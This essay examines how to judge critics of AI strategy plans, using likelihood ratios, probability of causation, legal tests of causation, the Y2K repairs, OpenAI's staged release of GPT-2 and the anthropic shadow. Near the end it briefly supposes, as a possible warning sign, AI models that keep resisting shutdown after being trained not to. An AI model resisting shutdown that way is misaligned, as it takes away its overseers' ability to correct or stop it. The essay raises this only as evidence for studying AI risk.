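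One outcome also won't settle a disagreement about how likely the flaw was to begin with. Suppose a sceptic gives the flaw a 20% chance of being real and a believer gives it 80%. A collapse, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, would move them to 26% and 85%. The leader's exit within six months, with a ratio of 8, would move them to 67% and 97%.

The figure of 36 cases is much less certain because it depends on the assumed probabilities of collapse. It becomes about 146 if they are 0.6 and 0.5, and about four if they are 0.9 and 0.3. Halving the gap between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. So a critic who believes a flaw is overwhelming could hope to prove it from a handful of pacts, if the industry ever produced that many independent ones. For flaws that make a plan only somewhat worse, there will be too few cases on any reasonable assumptions.

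### The critic's record

A critic may have commented on many plans even though each plan ran only once. That track record is not direct evidence of whether the pact's flaw is real, but an observer can use it to judge whether this critic's warnings deserve a starting confidence above 50%. Suppose a skilled critic is right about 80% of the time and a guesser is right half the time. One correct call is 1.6 times as likely from a skilled critic as from a guesser (0.8 ÷ 0.5), so it raises the observer's confidence that the critic is skilled from 50% to 62%. Eight correct calls and two wrong ones are 6.9 times as likely from a skilled critic, so together they raise that confidence from 50% to 87%.

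That comparison assumes a guesser would be right half the time. If nine plans in ten fail, a critic who condemns every plan will be right 90% of the time without examining any of them. A fair test therefore compares the critic with a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* makes this comparison for a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters" with outstanding records, made predictions about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change.

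Records also need to be long. Statisticians often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by about 0.1. After 100 questions, their average scores must differ by more than 0.02 before equal skill looks implausible, and few critics of AI strategy have made that many gradable predictions.

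Scores also depend on the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in seven AI forecasting models' scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to establish a general law, but a critic who took on easy targets could look better than one who took on hard ones. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

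A single spectacular success can even count against a critic's judgment. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) derives this from a model of forecasting and reports the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. This happens because people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Suppose ten critics in a hundred predict a sudden collapse for every plan, while the other ninety are careful and foresee only one sudden collapse in ten. When a plan does collapse suddenly, all ten reckless critics will have predicted it, along with about nine careful ones. The leader's exit from the pact is still strong evidence about the flaw, but it is poor evidence that the person who predicted it has good judgment unless we also know how many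 other sudden collapses that person predicted.

### Ten calls that are really one

Predictions that depend on the same fact provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who in 2023 faces many questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster could guess the winner of the 2024 presidential election and answer every other question as if that guess were right. If the guess had an even chance of being right, this strategy would produce an excellent score half the time from one lucky guess.

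A critic of AI strategy can unintentionally make many predictions that depend on the same thing. Someone who believes that companies under commercial pressure break every voluntary promise might predict that ten different pledges will fail. All ten may fail if competition stays fierce, or hold if investors lose interest in AI.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where the errors of any two sources have the same correlation *r*, *n* sources are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more sources with that correlation would never raise the total above two.

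The 2022 tournament included four questions on AI performance, and AI did better on all of them than most participants expected. Experts had given a probability of 8.6% to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and superforecasters had given 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65. That would strongly favour the experts if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast AI was improving, so the true figure could be much closer to the ratio for a single question. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

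The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants with the best short-term records did not share a view of the long-term dangers. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero.

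## If the plan failed, did the named flaw cause it?

Suppose everyone now agrees that the missing penalty made the pact more likely to collapse, and the pact has collapsed. The missing penalty may still not have caused the collapse, because pacts with penalties collapse too. Likelihood ratios don't help here, because everyone already accepts that the flaw is real.

We need the probability of causation, the chance that a failure which did happen would not have happened without the flaw. Suppose the pact had a 0.7 probability of failing as the firms signed it, and 0.5 if the drafters had added a penalty. The probability of causation could then be 29%, but it could also be more than twice that. The 29% figure assumes that 50 of every 70 collapses would have happened even with the penalty, so the flaw caused only the other 20.

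### A range instead of a number

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives limits on the probability that the flaw caused the failure. The limits are based on the risk ratio (RR), the probability of failure with the flaw divided by the probability without it. For the pact, RR is 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4.

- The probability of causation is at least the larger of 0 and 1 − 1/RR. For the pact, 1 − 1/1.4 = 0.286, or about 29%.
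- It is at most the smaller of 1 and the probability of *no* failure without the flaw, divided by the probability of failure with it. For the pact, 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.714, or about 71%.

More data would not narrow this range. Perfect records of a million similar pacts would give the 0.7 and the 0.5 exactly, but the range would still be 29% to 71%. To see why, suppose that each of 100 pacts has two fixed potential outcomes, one without a penalty and one with it. There are then four types of pact. Let *x* be the number of pacts that a penalty would rescue.

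| Type of pact | Without a penalty | With a penalty | Number in 100 | Fewest rescues | Most rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued | Collapses | Holds | *x* | 20 | 50 |
| Doomed | Collapses | Collapses | 70 − *x* | 50 | 20 |
| Spoiled | Holds | Collapses | *x* − 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Safe | Holds | Holds | 50 − *x* | 30 | 0 |

No count can be negative, so *x* lies between 20 and 50. In both of the last two columns, 70 pacts collapse without a penalty and 50 collapse with one. The records would look identical, because nobody sees the same pact both with and without a penalty. The pact that collapsed is either rescued or doomed, and the chance that it is a rescued one is *x* ÷ 70, which runs from 29% to 71%.

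Courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, where a claimant usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. According to *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000), courts have often required a risk ratio (RR) above 2. A ratio that high is a sound reason to find for the claimant, because the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/RR, which is then above one half. In the trial of aspirin for headaches, the ratio is 30% ÷ 12% = 2.5, and the chance that the aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%. But a ratio below 2 does not show that the probability is under one half. The pact's ratio is 1.4, and the possible probabilities range from well below 50% to well above it. Dawid and colleagues express sympathy for a judge who has to rule on "the balance of probabilities" when the best available answer is between 0.4 and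 0.8.

Critics have an especially weak case for causation when a plan was fragile even without the flaw they named. Suppose pacts with penalties fail half the time and pacts without penalties always fail. The probability that the lack of penalties caused a given pact's collapse is then exactly 50%, because half of the pacts without penalties would have collapsed anyway. Failure rates alone can't show that the missing penalties probably caused the collapse.

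A critic has a much stronger case that the flaw caused the failure when such failures are rare without it. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, give the example of Anders, a 20-year-old who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, soon after a Covid-19 vaccination. The risk for a young man like him was only about 3 in 10,000, but the illness was so much rarer without the vaccine that they put the probability that the vaccine caused his at 97% or more. Likewise, a critic may warn of a disaster that almost never happens and still have a strong case that the flaw caused it in the one plan where it does.

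### What the range takes for granted

Investigators can replace the range with a single figure if they assume monotonicity, which here means that repairing the flaw never causes a failure. No pacts are then spoiled, so *x* must be 20 and the answer is exactly 29%. Tian and Pearl prove more generally that the probability of causation equals 1 − 1/RR under monotonicity and without confounding.

Assuming that the repair does no harm gives the critic the lowest figure in the range. Penalties reduce the number of collapses by 20 in every 100 pacts, so if they do no harm, they rescue 20 pacts. If they also spoil 30 pacts that would otherwise have held, they must rescue 50 to produce the same net gain.

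Evidence can refute monotonicity but can hardly confirm it. If pacts with penalties failed more often than pacts without, the assumption would be false. If they fail less often, it may still be false, because an investigator would need to see the same pact with and without penalties to know that it failed only because of them. The assumption looks doubtful for the pact. A nervous firm might walk out before a penalty clause took effect, or a court might find an agreement with fines more like a cartel than one without. The 29% figure therefore depends on an assumption that a defender of the pact would have to argue for.

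Even the full range depends on the absence of confounding, meaning that pacts with and without penalties must be alike in everything else that affects collapse. Musio and Dawid use invented figures to show how badly an analysis can go wrong otherwise, and we can apply their figures to pacts.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of industry. In one, penalties work: 80% of pacts collapse without them and 20% with them. In the other, penalties offend the firms, so 20% of pacts collapse without them and 80% with them. Suppose also that drafters tend to misjudge their industry, so that 80% of pacts lack a penalty in industries where one would help, and only 20% lack one in industries where it would hurt. Across both kinds of industry, 68% of pacts collapse whether or not they have penalties. An investigator who ignored the kind of industry would conclude that penalties make no difference.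 For a collapsed pact without a penalty, the formula would then put the probability of causation between 0 and 47%, when the correct range is 71% to 100%.

Better information can narrow the range as well as correct it. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, an exposure doubles the probability of an outcome overall, so the probability of causation is at least 50%. The population consists of two equal groups, and the exposure multiplies the probability of the outcome by five in one and halves it in the other. For someone known to be in the first group, the lower limit rises from 50% to 80%. Even if the person's group is unknown, it rises from 50% to 67%.

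Knowing the mechanism can lower the upper limit if the exposure acts only through one intermediate step and investigators know how often each stage leads to the next. With the same overall rates as in the aspirin trial, some figures for the intermediate step narrow the range from 60–100% to 60–76%. For the pact, the obvious intermediate step is the leader's exit. Nobody has the failure rates for AI agreements that either refinement needs, so a real dispute would start with more uncertainty than any of these ranges show.

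### A plan with two fatal flaws

So far, "the flaw caused the collapse" has meant that the pact would have held but for the flaw. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. It works well for most plans. But when two causes work only in combination, as the American troop surge and the Sunni tribes' change of sides may have done in Iraq in 2007, each passes the test. The probabilities of causation for different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, so a critic can more safely call a flaw "a cause" of the failure than "the cause".

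It is harder to tell which flaw caused a plan to fail when either would have been enough alone. Suppose two critics examined the pact before the firms signed it. An economist warned that it had no penalty, so the first firm to take the lead would leave. A lawyer warned that competition law forbids such private agreements, so a court would strike the pact down. Both flaws are real, and either would end the pact without the other. If one firm then takes the lead and a customer sues, the pact can end in two ways.

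In one ending, the leader walks out on the same morning that the court voids the pact. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome. The court would still have ended the pact if the drafters had added a penalty, and the leader would still have left if the terms had been lawful, so neither flaw passes the but-for test. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to start the forest fire.

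In the other ending, the leader walks out in month fourteen and the pact dissolves before the court can void it, as it was due to do in month sixteen. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another could. In the standard example from philosophy, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though her rock broke the bottle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption led David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, to revise it fairly radically.

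The but-for test can't be the only test of a cause. If it were, neither critic would be right in either ending. A defender of the pact could answer the economist by pointing to the court, and the lawyer by pointing to the leader, and conclude that neither fatal flaw caused the collapse. Yet the pact would have held if the drafters had repaired both.

A more exact description of the outcome supports the economist in the pre-emption case. Dawid and Musio point out that investigators must fix a time frame when the outcome is death, because everyone dies eventually. The same applies to the pact. The missing penalty made no difference to whether the pact was in force after two years, but it decided whether the pact was in force in month fifteen, so the economist can fairly say that the flaw shortened the slowdown by two months. Fixing a time frame does not help when the leader and the court act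 on the same morning.

### Two repairs to the test

The legal scholar Richard Wright defends a different test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes his description of a cause as "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". To apply the test, an investigator looks for a set of conditions that were actually present and together were enough for the outcome, then asks whether the set would still be enough without the suspected cause.

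NESS gives a sensible answer when the leader and the court act together. One firm's lead and the missing penalty were together enough to end the pact, but the lead alone was not. The lawsuit and the unlawful terms were also enough together, but the lawsuit alone was not. The missing penalty and the unlawful terms are therefore both causes, and both critics were right. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly accept it once they know about it.

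Halpern objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined, which matters in cases of pre-emption. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poison and the drinking look like a sufficient set, so the poison seems to count as a cause of her death. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she is not. But Halpern argues that this extra condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because once Pamela drinks the poisoned tea she will soon be dead, whether the poison kills her or something else kills her first.

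The same dispute would arise over the lawyer's flaw, since unlawful terms and a pending lawsuit guaranteed that the pact would be gone by month sixteen. Wright answers that a set of conditions must bring about the outcome through a causal law, not merely guarantee it. Beckers thinks this can be made precise and offers a formal version. That version needs a model of which events produce which, so the simple wording of the test does not settle pre-emption by itself.

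Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, begin with such a model, describing a case by a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. They keep the but-for test but allow the investigator to run it under altered circumstances. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies the rule for what may be altered. The investigator may hold chosen facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that this looks "somewhat ad hoc" at first, but it handles the bottle case well. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and takes away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

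When the leader leaves in month fourteen, the steps are these:

1. The court never voided the pact. Hold that fact fixed.
2. Add a penalty. The leader stays, no ruling comes, and the pact holds, so the missing penalty was a cause of the collapse.
3. Now put the penalty aside and make the terms lawful instead. The leader still leaves, and no fact about what actually happened can be held fixed in a way that saves the pact. The unlawful terms were not a cause.

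So the economist, not the lawyer, was right about the cause of the collapse. Most people would have said the same without equations.

The objection is that the answer for the other ending, where the leader and the court act together, depends on the version of the definition. Under Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 version and their 2005 revision, each flaw is a cause, because the investigator may suppose the other flaw was absent. Halpern's 2015 version does not allow this, since the other flaw was actually there. Only the pair of flaws counts as a cause, and each flaw is "part of a cause". If we add variables that record whether the pact collapsed through the leader, the court or both, each flaw becomes a full cause again, even under the 2015 version, although the collapse itself is the same in every case.

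Halpern and Pearl see the dependence on a model as an advantage, because it turns the dispute into one about which model best describes the world. That is a fair defence of relying on a choice of variables, but it doesn't justify the changes in the definition. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. Researchers have mostly tested definitions against people's intuitions about examples, and Beckers (2021) argues in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that this method alone cannot produce a consensus.

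These definitions also do not fully fit the figures for the pact. The equations in the standard definition are deterministic, whereas a penalty only lowers the probability of collapse from 0.7 to 0.5. Dawid and Musio judged in 2021 that the general understanding of competing causes was not yet mature and that deterministic accounts do not translate easily into statistical ones. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) extends the formal approach to models that include chance.

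For judging critics, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Under NESS and every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, both critics get at least a share of the credit when two fatal flaws act together. One way to measure the share is Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause being judged alone. A voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1 in a 6–5 election and 1/6 in an 11–0 election, where five other votes would have to change first. Each flaw in the pact would have a responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome depends on either one once the other is repaired.

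If another problem ends the plan before the named flaw can, the critic was wrong about the cause but may have given the more useful warning. After the leader walks out in month fourteen, the firms might draft a new pact with a large penalty but the same unlawful terms, and that pact would fail for the reason the lawyer gave.

### Diagnosis and advice

Even if the red team was right about why the pact failed, its advice to use a binding law instead may not have been good. The law would have had penalties, but it could have failed in other ways, such as through a long delay in the legislature or a regulator too weak to enforce it. Suppose the law would have failed with probability 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the pact. Choosing the law would then have reduced the probability of failure by five percentage points, which may not have been worth the effort of passing it.

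The formula that limits the probability of causation also limits the chance that a slowdown that failed under the pact would have succeeded under the law. The lower limit is 1 − 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or about 7%, and the upper limit is 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 50%. In 100 cases, between 5 and 35 of the 70 slowdowns that fail under the pact would succeed under the law. So the missing penalty could have a 71% chance of being the cause of the failure even if the recommended law had only a 7% chance of preventing it.

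The upper figure is no extra reason to prefer the law. If the law rescues 35 of the slowdowns that the pact would lose, it must also lose all 30 that the pact would keep. The net gain is five in every 100 however many slowdowns the law rescues, so someone choosing between the two plans needs only their failure rates. The number of rescues matters for assigning blame afterwards.

In this example, the red team correctly identified what was wrong with the pact, but it should have recommended fixing the pact rather than replacing it with a law. Adding a penalty to the pact would have lowered the probability of failure to 0.5, compared with 0.65 under the law.

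If a firm wants to delete the penalty from a draft of the next pact, the drafter may need a different figure, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency. Here it is the chance that deleting the penalty would make a pact collapse that would hold with it. In the table of four types, 50 pacts in 100 hold with a penalty, and between 20 and 50 of those collapse without one, so the probability is between 40% and 100%. The range for the claim that the missing penalty caused a past collapse is lower, at 29% to 71%, so the same failure rates support a stronger claim about the next pact than about the last one.

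## If the feared disaster never came, was the critic wrong?

Now suppose the pact holds for the full two years. The red team predicted a collapse, so it looks wrong, and as the earlier arithmetic showed, an observer should become less confident that the flaw was real. But the pact could have held for several reasons, and some of them don't count against the red team.

| Why was there no collapse? | For example | What an investigator should find |
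|---|---|---|
| The flaw was not real | Leaving never looked attractive, even to a firm with a long lead | The leader considered leaving and saw no gain in it; similar pacts that nobody repaired also hold |
| The firms heeded the warning | They read the report and added a penalty | A dated change that cites the warning; similar pacts without the change do worse |
| Another safeguard held | The leader prepared to leave, and a regulator talked it out of leaving | An attempt to leave, and a record of what stopped it |
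| Luck | No firm ever took the lead | The conditions for a collapse never arose, or something nobody had planned prevented it |
| The collapse is still to come | One firm's lead is growing slowly | The conditions for a collapse are building up, and the critic's deadline has not passed |

If the firms added a penalty, nobody ever tried the plan that the red team attacked, so two quiet years don't test it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how people can make a false belief true by acting on it. For example, depositors who fear that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The reverse is a prediction that leads people to act in a way that makes it untrue. Merton called this a suicidal prophecy, and it is now better known as a self-defeating prophecy. Most red teams hope their warnings will have this effect. When they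 do, the outcome looks the same as it would after a false alarm, and only the traces in the right-hand column can distinguish the two.

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s many experts were warning that payrolls, bank systems, and chips built into lifts, power stations and telephone exchanges would fail on 1 January 2000. A minority expected civilisation to break down, and some people stored water and canned food.

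The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K bug, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. One estimate of worldwide spending was $500 billion. When the date came, there were hundreds of reported computer faults, including some late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange. Operators corrected most faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption. The committee judged that the effort had been justified.

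In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He had said much the same before 1 January 2000. Sceptics wanted to repair only the few systems that had to keep running and "fix on failure" everywhere else, as people do with ordinary software bugs.

The millennium bug was real. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) records that the Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and that 35% needed fixing. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that a Sheffield hospital that failed to protect its software gave 150 incorrect prenatal screening results. Four women whom it had wrongly told they were at low risk gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the failure for four months, which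 is also evidence against waiting for systems to fail before fixing them, at least for some systems.

The fear about built-in chips was mostly mistaken. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. So that part of the warning didn't come true because there was very little to go wrong, while the calm in mainframe software could still have come from the repairs.

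### Countries and firms that did little

Italy had prepared late for Y2K. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around 1 January 2000. When a forecast shortly before the new year suggested that disruption would be limited, Computerworld quoted an analyst who called the idea that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready "ridiculous".

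Italy did little to prepare for Y2K and had no disaster. Neither did most small firms and schools that had done little, including those in countries with large repair programmes. If repairs had prevented a disaster in the United States, places without them should have suffered one, unless something else protected them. The US Senate's Y2K committee had expected few problems at home, but it found the lack of problems abroad "somewhat surprising".

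One explanation is that these countries depended less on computers. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's Y2K work, said this of developing countries in an interview reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Quiggin accepts that it might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. Countries with older equipment should also have had more trouble, since the bug was most common in old mainframe software.

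A better explanation is that late starters used other people's work. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of mainframe code in 1996, and that automated tools later cut this to a few pennies. A late starter could therefore repair the same code for perhaps a fiftieth of the 1996 cost. Early starters had also found out which chips were harmless, so others didn't have to test them all again. The center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Because of that adjustment, having fewer computers can't explain the gap, but cheaper repairs could explain some of it.

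Quiggin objects that there should have been little to copy if the job really required people to check vast numbers of individual devices. That is a fair point against the original warnings, but it applies less to the tools for mainframe code. Quiggin also asks why Australia did not wait and copy others, as Italy did. That might have been wise for Australia alone, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools and test the chips first.

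Outsiders may also have underestimated how much work the late starters did. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out that big companies in Italy and Spain had certainly not ignored the problem. The Senate committee added that many organisations abroad simply turned their computers' clocks back, a temporary fix, or kept extra staff on standby. Some smaller faults, such as incorrect invoices, may also have gone unreported, though a national power cut could not have been hidden. Thirty-two countries listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some there. According to Deseret News, the committee's chairman told the Senate that many people were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

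By Quiggin's account, Italy worked on its critical systems and left most of the rest. That is close to what the sceptics recommended, so the lack of trouble in Italy supports their plan much better than it supports doing nothing. People rarely try a critic's alternative at the same time as the main plan. But Italy used tools and knowledge that other countries had paid for, so its result can't show how the sceptics' plan would have worked if every country had adopted it.

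The small firms are stronger evidence for fixing on failure, because overlooked repairs can't explain the results at the many firms that made none. But these firms could write invoices by hand while they fixed a fault. A large bank could not have done that, so the lesson may not apply there.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this left time between releases to study the risks and benefits.

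Many researchers thought OpenAI had no need to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, saying the model was nothing special and OpenAI had withheld it for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

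When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of spam and phishing but no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but not that anyone had tried it. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

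Those nine months can't settle the argument, because both sides would have predicted little misuse. Defenders of the caution would have expected it because the strongest version was not yet public, and critics because the model was too weak or too awkward to be worth abusing. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

The period after November 2019 is more informative because OpenAI was no longer holding anything back. If the staged release had been preventing widespread abuse, that abuse should have followed soon after the full release. In *Import AI 375*, Jack Clark (2024), OpenAI's former policy director, wrote that every misuse on the company's list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use had probably been low-grade text that people produced to make money, which was not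 on the list. Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining an abuser as skilled and well funded as itself, when large-scale misuse wasn't possible until there were tools anyone could use.

OpenAI was largely right about what language models would be used for and wrong about how soon. The critics were probably right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but the delay might still have been worthwhile for other reasons. It gave OpenAI time to build a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. Clark had also argued in 2019 that AI researchers would need precedents for handling risky work and would have to set them, and that reason for the delay holds even if nobody misused GPT-2.

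OpenAI's caution may even have backfired. Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more people to build and release similar models, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can check whether fewer people would have done so if OpenAI had released everything at once in 2019.

### Near misses

In a near miss, a failure begins but stops short of the feared harm. A near miss can be better evidence than a record with no incidents because it leaves traces of the failure and of whatever stopped it, though people can still interpret it in opposite ways.

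Surveys before 2000 found that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. Some observers thought this showed how widespread the problem was. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, whose final report Quiggin quotes, believed it also showed that companies could fix most faults without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin used the council's point against the repair programme, since a fault that a company can fix unnoticed hardly needs an expensive repair in advance.

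These readings are compatible. The faults showed that the bug existed in most companies, and the companies coped, which showed that faults of this size were survivable. Neither fact shows what would have happened if a thousand such faults had happened on the same morning, with every repair team already busy.

The answer depends mostly on what prevented the failure. Suppose the leading firm decides to leave the pact, but its board blocks the decision by one vote because a director's flight was delayed. The flaw the red team identified was plainly real, and the pact survived by luck. If the board instead blocks the decision because the firm had promised in its customer contracts to stay, the flaw was still real, but the contracts were a dependable safeguard against it. In that case, the red team correctly identified the weakness but may have overestimated the danger it posed.

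A safeguard that has worked every time can still be unreliable. If it fails one time in ten, it has a 35% chance of stopping ten accidents in a row (0.9^10). Ten such rescues mean that the system depended on its last safeguard ten times, though a manager may take them as evidence that the system works.

### When nobody would be left to notice

Some critics of AI strategy fear human extinction, not just a broken pact. Clark observes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they are convinced that badly managed AI could end the world. If a plan does kill everyone, nobody will be left to say that its critics were right. So any record that survivors keep will contain only failed predictions of extinction, however large the danger was. Every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, but this would also be true in a very dangerous world.

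Physicists have met a similar problem in judging whether a natural event could destroy the Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that the planet's long survival does not show that such events are rare, because any observer must find that its own species has survived so far. The paper proposes a limit on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes that avoids this bias.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the effect its usual name. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), uses a toy model to argue that the effect leads survivors to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. To use invented numbers, say intelligent life could develop on 100 planets. A giant impact strikes 50 of them, and only 5 of those recover well enough to produce observers. Observers exist on 55 planets, and only 5 of the 55, or 9%, find a giant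 impact in their past. The true rate was 50%, so most observers who estimated the risk from their own planet's record would put it much too low.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the effect biases estimates of risk from the historical record. In a simple version of the argument, survival is also evidence. If an impact strikes only one of 100 safer planets, observers with a quiet past exist on 99 of them, compared with 50 of the dangerous planets. Being alive with a quiet past is therefore about twice as probable on a safer planet, the same ratio a distant astronomer would use after seeing that a planet had escaped an impact. The bias appears only if observers take their own existence for granted. They then compare the share of observers who have a quiet past, which is 91% on the dangerous planets and 99.9% on the safer ones, so a quiet past gives them almost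 no evidence of safety.

The disagreement is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. In ordinary life they do. A patient who wakes up after an operation of unknown risk can reasonably think the operation a little safer than they did beforehand, even though they could not have thought anything if they had died. This favours the reply, at least for people who already exist when the danger begins, which in the case of AI includes everyone now living.

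On this view, survival is ordinary evidence against a critic who warned of extinction, and its strength depends on the prediction. Suppose an observer is 50% confident in the critic's theory and thinks there is no danger if the theory is false. If the theory gives a plan a 90% chance of killing everyone within two years, and two years pass safely, the observer's confidence should fall to 9%. If the theory gives only a 10% chance, it should fall to 47%. Someone who thinks the selection effect prevents survivors from learning anything from survival would stay at 50% in both cases. Survival should not raise anyone's confidence in the critic on either view.

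The effect also applies only to disasters that leave few or no observers. A critic whose predicted wars or financial crashes fail to happen can't use it as an excuse, because people survive those and write about them. The effect may be modest even for natural catastrophes. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that survival hides some of the danger, but estimates that in most plausible cases the hidden danger shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years.

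### Are such critics unfalsifiable?

Critics who predict extinction face the charge that no evidence could count against them, because they can answer every year without a disaster with "not yet". Advocates of caution can also avoid being proved wrong. Quiggin noted that the people who recommended full Y2K repairs took little personal risk, since they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

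Critics can support their case by stating in advance what signs should appear well before the disaster if their reasoning is correct. The Y2K sceptics could test theirs in 1999. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But no critical failures were reported in 1999, although many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year and some were poorly prepared. Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was therefore no critical failures. He recalls in *Y2K* that as 1999 went on, the sceptics predicted a non-event even for the countries and firms that had done little to prepare. Repairs could explain part of the quiet in 1999, but the sceptics were also right about the unprepared, where their prediction could easily have been proved wrong.

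Advocates of caution can make similar commitments. In August 2019, after releasing a mid-sized version of GPT-2, OpenAI said that malicious use of that version could change its plan to release the full one. It did not say how much misuse would be enough.

Intermediate signs may also be weaker evidence than they seem. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) judged that he had got nearly all of it right, with some errors of timing. That is good evidence that he understood how fast AI would advance, but much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will be disastrous, because an optimist could have made the same forecasts. A critic who predicts extinction needs to point to signs that an optimist would not expect, such as models that keep resisting shutdown after their developers have trained them not to. The critic's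 case is weaker if those signs fail to appear by the date the critic gave. If they do appear, they support the claim that people are losing control of AI, but nobody could confirm afterwards that losing control leads to extinction.

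## What can evidence from inside one case settle?

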